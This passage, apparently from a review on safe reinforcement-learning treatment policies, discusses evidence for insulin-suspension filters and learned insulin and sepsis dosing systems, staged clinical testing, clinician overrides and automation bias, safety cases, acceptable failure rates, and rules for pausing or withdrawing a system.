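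Later filters stop the insulin when they predict low glucose. The review *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* describes a randomised trial of one such filter over 42 nights. In the 45 adults and older adolescents, glucose readings fell below 60 mg/dL on 21% of nights with the filter and 33% without it. But glucose was above 180 mg/dL on 27% of mornings with the filter and 21% without it. In every 100 nights, the filter prevented about 12 nights with a low and added about six high mornings. The increase in high mornings was larger in children aged 11 to 14, from 32% to 42%. The trial had no serious adverse events.

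Simulation correctly showed that both kinds of filter reduce hypoglycaemia, but it was not a reliable guide to how much. In a test with 100 virtual patients, stopping insulin when glucose reached a low threshold reduced hypoglycaemia by only 5%, while stopping it when low glucose was predicted reduced it by 27%. In Bergenstal and colleagues' trial, the threshold filter cut the share of low readings at night by 40%. The simulation, unlike the trial, deliberately drove glucose down, and a filter that acts only after a low reading can do little when glucose falls fast. A developer who relied on the simulation might have abandoned a filter that works well on ordinary nights.

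Simple rules need not make glucose control much worse. The rule-based filter that Kwon and colleagues simulated greatly increased hyperglycaemia, but it gave carbohydrate and forced extra insulin, while the filters in these trials only stopped insulin.

The evidence for suspension extends well beyond these two trials. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* (2023) lists 11 studies of threshold and predictive suspension with 1,130 participants, ten of them randomised trials. Device manufacturers funded five of the trials and gave equipment or other support to three more.

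### Learned treatment policies on patients

Much of the evidence for learned policies still comes from old records. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) reports that its policy had a higher estimated reward than clinicians, based on the records of 920 patients and 649 more from outside the original data. This estimate has the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation. Later tests compared the policy's doses with clinicians' doses, but agreement with clinicians does not show that patients do better. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) also describes most of the evidence in sepsis as retrospective, and concludes that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence.

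Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, treated patients with an insulin policy they had trained in a patient model built from hospital records. The policy's doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones.

Finally, they used the policy for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. But there was no comparison group, and these patients would probably have improved under ordinary hospital treatment too. Seeing no severe events in 16 patients is also consistent with a true rate of up to 17%. The policy was also trained to imitate clinicians' doses, which is a kind of safeguard, but all 16 patients had the same system, so the trial could not measure how much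 this contributed.

A randomised trial by several of the same researchers gives stronger evidence. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a machine-learning system that recommends daily insulin doses, although it doesn't describe the system as reinforcement learning. For five days, 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes were treated using either the system's recommendations or those of senior specialists. Patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The 95% interval for the difference was −2.7 to 8.0 points, and its lower end was within the 6-point non-inferiority margin.

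A doctor reviewed each of the system's doses before the patient received it and accepted 752 of 760, so the trial tested the system and the doctor together. No group received unreviewed doses, so nobody knows whether the eight changes mattered. The fact that doctors changed only 1% of doses is not enough reason for a hospital to drop the review, since one of those eight doses could have been a dangerous overdose. Neither group had any episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, but with 75 patients on the system, the true five-day rate could still be as high as about 4%.

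Other trials are hard to combine with this one. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026) reviews randomised trials of systems that range from dose advice to automated pumps. The trials also differ in their patients, comparison treatments and outcomes, so a good result for an automated pump is little evidence about a system that advises doctors.

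### Four stages of testing

A developer can move from simulation to ordinary use in stages, each with more influence on patients than the last.

| Stage | What patients receive | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Usual care | Whether the data arrive correctly, and how often the filter would intervene | What the system's own choices would have done to patients |
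| Advice with approval | Treatment that a clinician has accepted | How clinicians use the advice, and whether obvious problems occur | Whether patients would have done as well without it |
| Randomised comparison | The system or usual care, by chance | The effect on common failures and on treatment goals | Rare failures, and results in other hospitals |
| Monitored use | The system | Rare or late failures, and changes over time | Whether the system caused a change in outcomes |

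In silent running, the system receives live data and makes recommendations, but nobody acts on them. This is a good test of a shield's forecasts for the doses that patients actually receive. For example, Kwon and colleagues' safety bound depends on how often their forecasts overestimate glucose by more than 10 mg/dL, and silent running could measure this in real patients.

But silent running can't show the outcomes of actions nobody took. Suppose a policy proposes ten units of insulin, the shield reduces this to six, and the doctor gives four. If the patient stays well, we learn something about four units, but not whether ten would have caused a failure or whether six would have prevented it. The four units also affect the patient's later condition, so silent running doesn't test the system in the situations its own treatment would have created.

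Patients whose doctors happened to agree with the system may differ from patients whose doctors didn't, so comparing their outcomes doesn't establish whether the system's doses are better. Wang and colleagues found in hospital records that glucose control was best when the actual dose was close to their policy's dose. This could mean that the policy's doses are better, or that doctors and the policy agree on easy patients and disagree on patients with unstable glucose, who would do worse on any dose.

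Only a trial that assigns treatment at random removes this problem. Such trials are worth the trouble because a system can look good on past records and still do harm. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes in real use.

To measure a filter's separate effect, a trial needs one group treated with the learned policy and the filter, and another treated with the same policy but no filter. Giving patients unfiltered doses that nobody had checked would usually be unethical, so a clinician would have to approve the doses in both groups. The clinician would catch some errors that the filter prevents, so the trial would underestimate what the filter could do alone. A third group given usual care would show whether either version is worth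 using.

Randomising individual patients may be impractical if staff have to follow two procedures in the same ward. Researchers could instead compare patients before and after the system is introduced, but new staff, a new drug or a milder flu season could explain any difference. Randomising whole wards or hospitals avoids most of this problem, although it requires more patients.

### Clinicians who override the system or rely on it

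A clinician who approves each dose is a second filter, and evaluators can measure its errors too. Festor and colleagues put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six simulated sepsis patients and saw a dose recommendation for each one. Four recommendations were safe and two were dangerously high or low. The researchers had written all six, but the doctors believed they came from a real AI system.

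| Doctor's response | Unsafe recommendations | Safe recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the recommendation | 83% | 29% |
| Would let it go ahead | 17% | 71% |

If we also count requests for a senior opinion, doctors caught 92% of the unsafe recommendations. But junior doctors asked for a second opinion much more often than senior ones, so this protection would be weaker at night if no senior doctor were available.

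At the rates in the table, most of the doctors' overrides would discard good advice if unsafe advice were rare. If ten of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, for example, doctors would stop about eight of the ten, along with 287 safe ones. In practice, they would probably learn to stop fewer recommendations, and might then miss more of the unsafe ones.

Doctors in a real hospital could also be less alert than those in the experiment. Those doctors knew that nobody had tested the system on patients, and a third of the recommendations they saw were unsafe. Festor and colleagues add that the unsafe doses were extreme, which may have made them unusually easy to catch.

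Advice can also influence doctors who don't follow it completely. Festor and colleagues measured this as

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who planned 0.1 units, saw a recommendation of 0.5 and chose 0.2 would have an influence score of 0.25. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. If the scores really are similar, unsafe advice changes the dose more, because an extreme recommendation is further from the dose the doctor first planned.

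Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, propose a workflow that would help measure it. The doctor records a dose, sees the system's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. An evaluator can tell whether the doctor had already chosen the recommended dose or changed to match it. Such a record would have helped show whether doctors in Ying and colleagues' trial accepted 99% of the doses because the doses were good or because accepting them was easy.

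Patients override filters too. In Bergenstal and colleagues' trial, 43% of night-time suspensions lasted less than five minutes, presumably in many cases because the patient woke up and restarted the pump. The trial measured the benefit with these overrides included, which is the benefit that matters for ordinary use.

### A safety case for sepsis treatment

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Health IT systems in the English National Health Service need one. Jia and colleagues wrote a partial safety case for a learned policy that recommends fluids and vasopressors for sepsis.

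Their team of safety engineers, machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant first listed what could go wrong in vasopressor treatment, such as a missing, unnecessary, late or wrong dose. They then traced one hazard, a sudden change of dose, back through the workflow and found 19 possible causes, from a kinked tube to a doctor who accepts bad advice.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The patient receives a suddenly higher or lower vasopressor dose |
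| Possible harm | Strokes, heart attacks or an irregular heartbeat |
| One cause | The policy recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it |
| Requirement | Sudden changes in recommended doses must be close to clinicians' practice |
| Evidence | The share of test patients with a large jump in dose |
| Claim | The design and the other safeguards control the risk |

They defined a large jump as a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses, which in practice meant going from no vasopressor to the highest dose level, or the reverse. They then counted how many of 2,160 test patients had at least one:

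| Source of the doses | Patients with a large jump |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original policy | 756 (35%) |
| Modified policy | 170 (8%) |

The original policy clearly failed the requirement. Jia and colleagues gave the policy information about the latest change in dose and penalized large jumps during training. These changes removed 77.5% of the cases, and they concluded that the modified policy met the requirement.

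That conclusion is generous, because the modified policy still made large jumps for almost three times as many patients as clinicians did, and the requirement did not define "close". The policy would have failed if a margin of two percentage points had been set in advance. The doses also came from old records, so the test shows what the policy would have recommended but not how patients would have responded.

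A penalty in training discourages jumps in dose but doesn't rule them out. A filter could prevent them by limiting how much the dose can change at each step. That limit would itself need to be listed as a hazard, because it could delay a large increase that a patient urgently needs.

Even so, the structure is valuable because it exposes such gaps. A reader can trace the claim back to the 8% and disagree with it. Jia and colleagues also keep the top claim suitably modest. They describe the risk as "controlled" because they consider it unrealistic to eliminate risk in sepsis treatment. They completed the argument for only one hazard and left the fluids and the other vasopressor hazards for later work.

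Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied a similar method to four hazards in another sepsis policy, the AI Clinician. The hazards included low blood pressure with little or no treatment, and high blood pressure with the maximum vasopressor dose. In the records, clinicians made one of these unsafe decisions at 2.2% of data points. The original policy would have made one at 2.0%, and a version with penalties for unsafe decisions at 1.9%.

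The difference is small, and its meaning depends on whether the definition of "unsafe" is right. By that definition, clinicians left very low blood pressure largely untreated in 54% of cases. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) also notes that a single blood pressure target does not suit all sepsis patients. Some decisions counted as hazards may therefore have been good care, and a policy that avoided them could be worse.

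### How many failures are acceptable

Once evaluators have estimated the remaining failure rate, someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. Four common rules can lead to different decisions about the same system. Suppose 5% of patients have a serious failure under current care and 4% do with a new system. A stricter setting would lower the new system's rate to 3.5% but would cause a few more alarms.

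| Rule | Decision |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 3% | Reject the system |
| No worse than current care | Accept it |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Accept it only with the stricter setting |
| Benefit against risk | Accept it if the benefits are worth the 4% risk |

A fixed limit is easy to check and hard to adjust after a bad result. But a limit below V_min, the lowest achievable failure rate, would reject even the safest policy and leave patients with worse care. A 10% limit would do this in the ICU-Sepsis model. Fixed limits work best for failures that only the system can cause, such as a tenfold overdose from a software error, because V_min is then close to zero.

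Comparing the system with current care avoids holding it to an impossible standard, but it can make poor care permanent. It can also let care get worse over time. If each new system is allowed a failure rate one percentage point higher than the last, five replacements could raise the rate by five points without any of them breaking the rule. Regulators can prevent both problems by comparing every new system with the best established treatment and by requiring a filter to reduce failures, not just avoid increasing them.

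"As low as reasonably practicable" is a principle from British safety law. It requires an organisation to keep reducing a risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle suits filters with an adjustable setting, because a curve of failures against task performance shows which reductions were available. However, developers know the costs best and have a reason to exaggerate them, so an independent review of the costs would help. The principle alone also sets no maximum risk, so a very dangerous system could pass if improving it were expensive enough. British safety regulators therefore add an upper limit above which a risk is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it.

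Weighing benefit against risk is the most flexible rule, and the only one that directly includes the treatment's benefits. It could justify a slightly higher risk of mild hypoglycaemia if far fewer patients went blind from years of high glucose. But it could also let a small convenience for thousands of people outweigh a few deaths. As with severity weights, patients and clinicians should choose the weights in advance, and evaluators should report deaths separately. Where each patient can choose, as with the threshold on an insulin pump, a single set of weights may be unnecessary.

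All four rules can hide unequal harm if evaluators apply them only to the average patient. Suppose a system treats 900 patients from one group and 100 from another, and 5% of each group have a failure under current care. With the system, the rate falls to 3% in the larger group and rises to 15% in the smaller one. Total failures fall from 50 to 42, but failures in the smaller group rise from 5 to 15. The trial of predictive insulin suspension had a milder difference of this kind, with mornings of high blood glucose increasing more in children aged 11 to 14 than in older patients.

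Evaluators can require that no group does worse than under current care, but small groups give too little evidence to check this reliably. If five of 100 patients have a failure, the 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the true rate could be double the observed one. With enough groups, some will also look worse by chance. Evaluators can reduce both problems by naming a few important groups in advance and recruiting extra patients from them. If a group is still too small for a firm conclusion, the system's approval can exclude it, or allow use only under closer supervision while evidence accumulates. An excluded group also misses any benefit from the system.

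### When to pause or withdraw a system

Testing has to continue after approval because patients, staff and equipment change. Jia and colleagues recommend updating the safety case during use, and suggest checking statistically whether deaths from sepsis have changed. Monitoring deaths alone would reveal problems very slowly. To detect a rise in mortality from 20% to 22% with 80% power, a hospital would need about 6,500 sepsis patients from before the system's introduction and 6,500 from after it. A hospital treating 500 sepsis patients a year would need 13 years to collect the second group.

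Hospitals therefore also need signals that change sooner. For the insulin shield, these could be forecast errors, the intervention rate, the share of doses that clinicians override, and the number of patients outside the range of the training data. A sudden change in any of these is a good reason to investigate, even though none of them is a failure rate.

Rules for stopping should exist before the first patient is treated, because it is easy to explain away each failure as it happens. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of a severe event per patient. The hospital could pause the system if six of the first 200 patients have one. A system with a true rate of 1% would trigger this rule less than 2% of the time, while one with a true rate of 4% would trigger it about 80% of the time. The hospital could combine such a rule with others:

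| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A sensor fails or a patient's data are missing | Stop the advice for that patient |
| The filter passes a clearly dangerous dose | Pause the system everywhere and look for the cause |
| Severe events reach the number set in advance | Pause the system and review every case |
| One group of patients does worse than expected | Pause use in that group |
| The developer changes the policy, fallback or threshold | Return to silent running, then repeat any trial whose result may no longer apply |
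| The review confirms an unacceptable failure rate that the developer can't correct | Withdraw the system |

Pausing the system should require less evidence than withdrawing it, because a pause is temporary and delaying it could lead to deaths. But a pause can also be unsafe, because clinicians who have relied on the system for years may have become less practised at choosing doses without it. Carr and colleagues' simulated agents also did far worse when they lost their shield suddenly than when they lost it gradually. Hospitals should therefore rehearse working without the system and decide in advance who will take over each patient's treatment. When only the newest version is at fault, returning to an earlier version that passed its trial may be safer than switching the system off.
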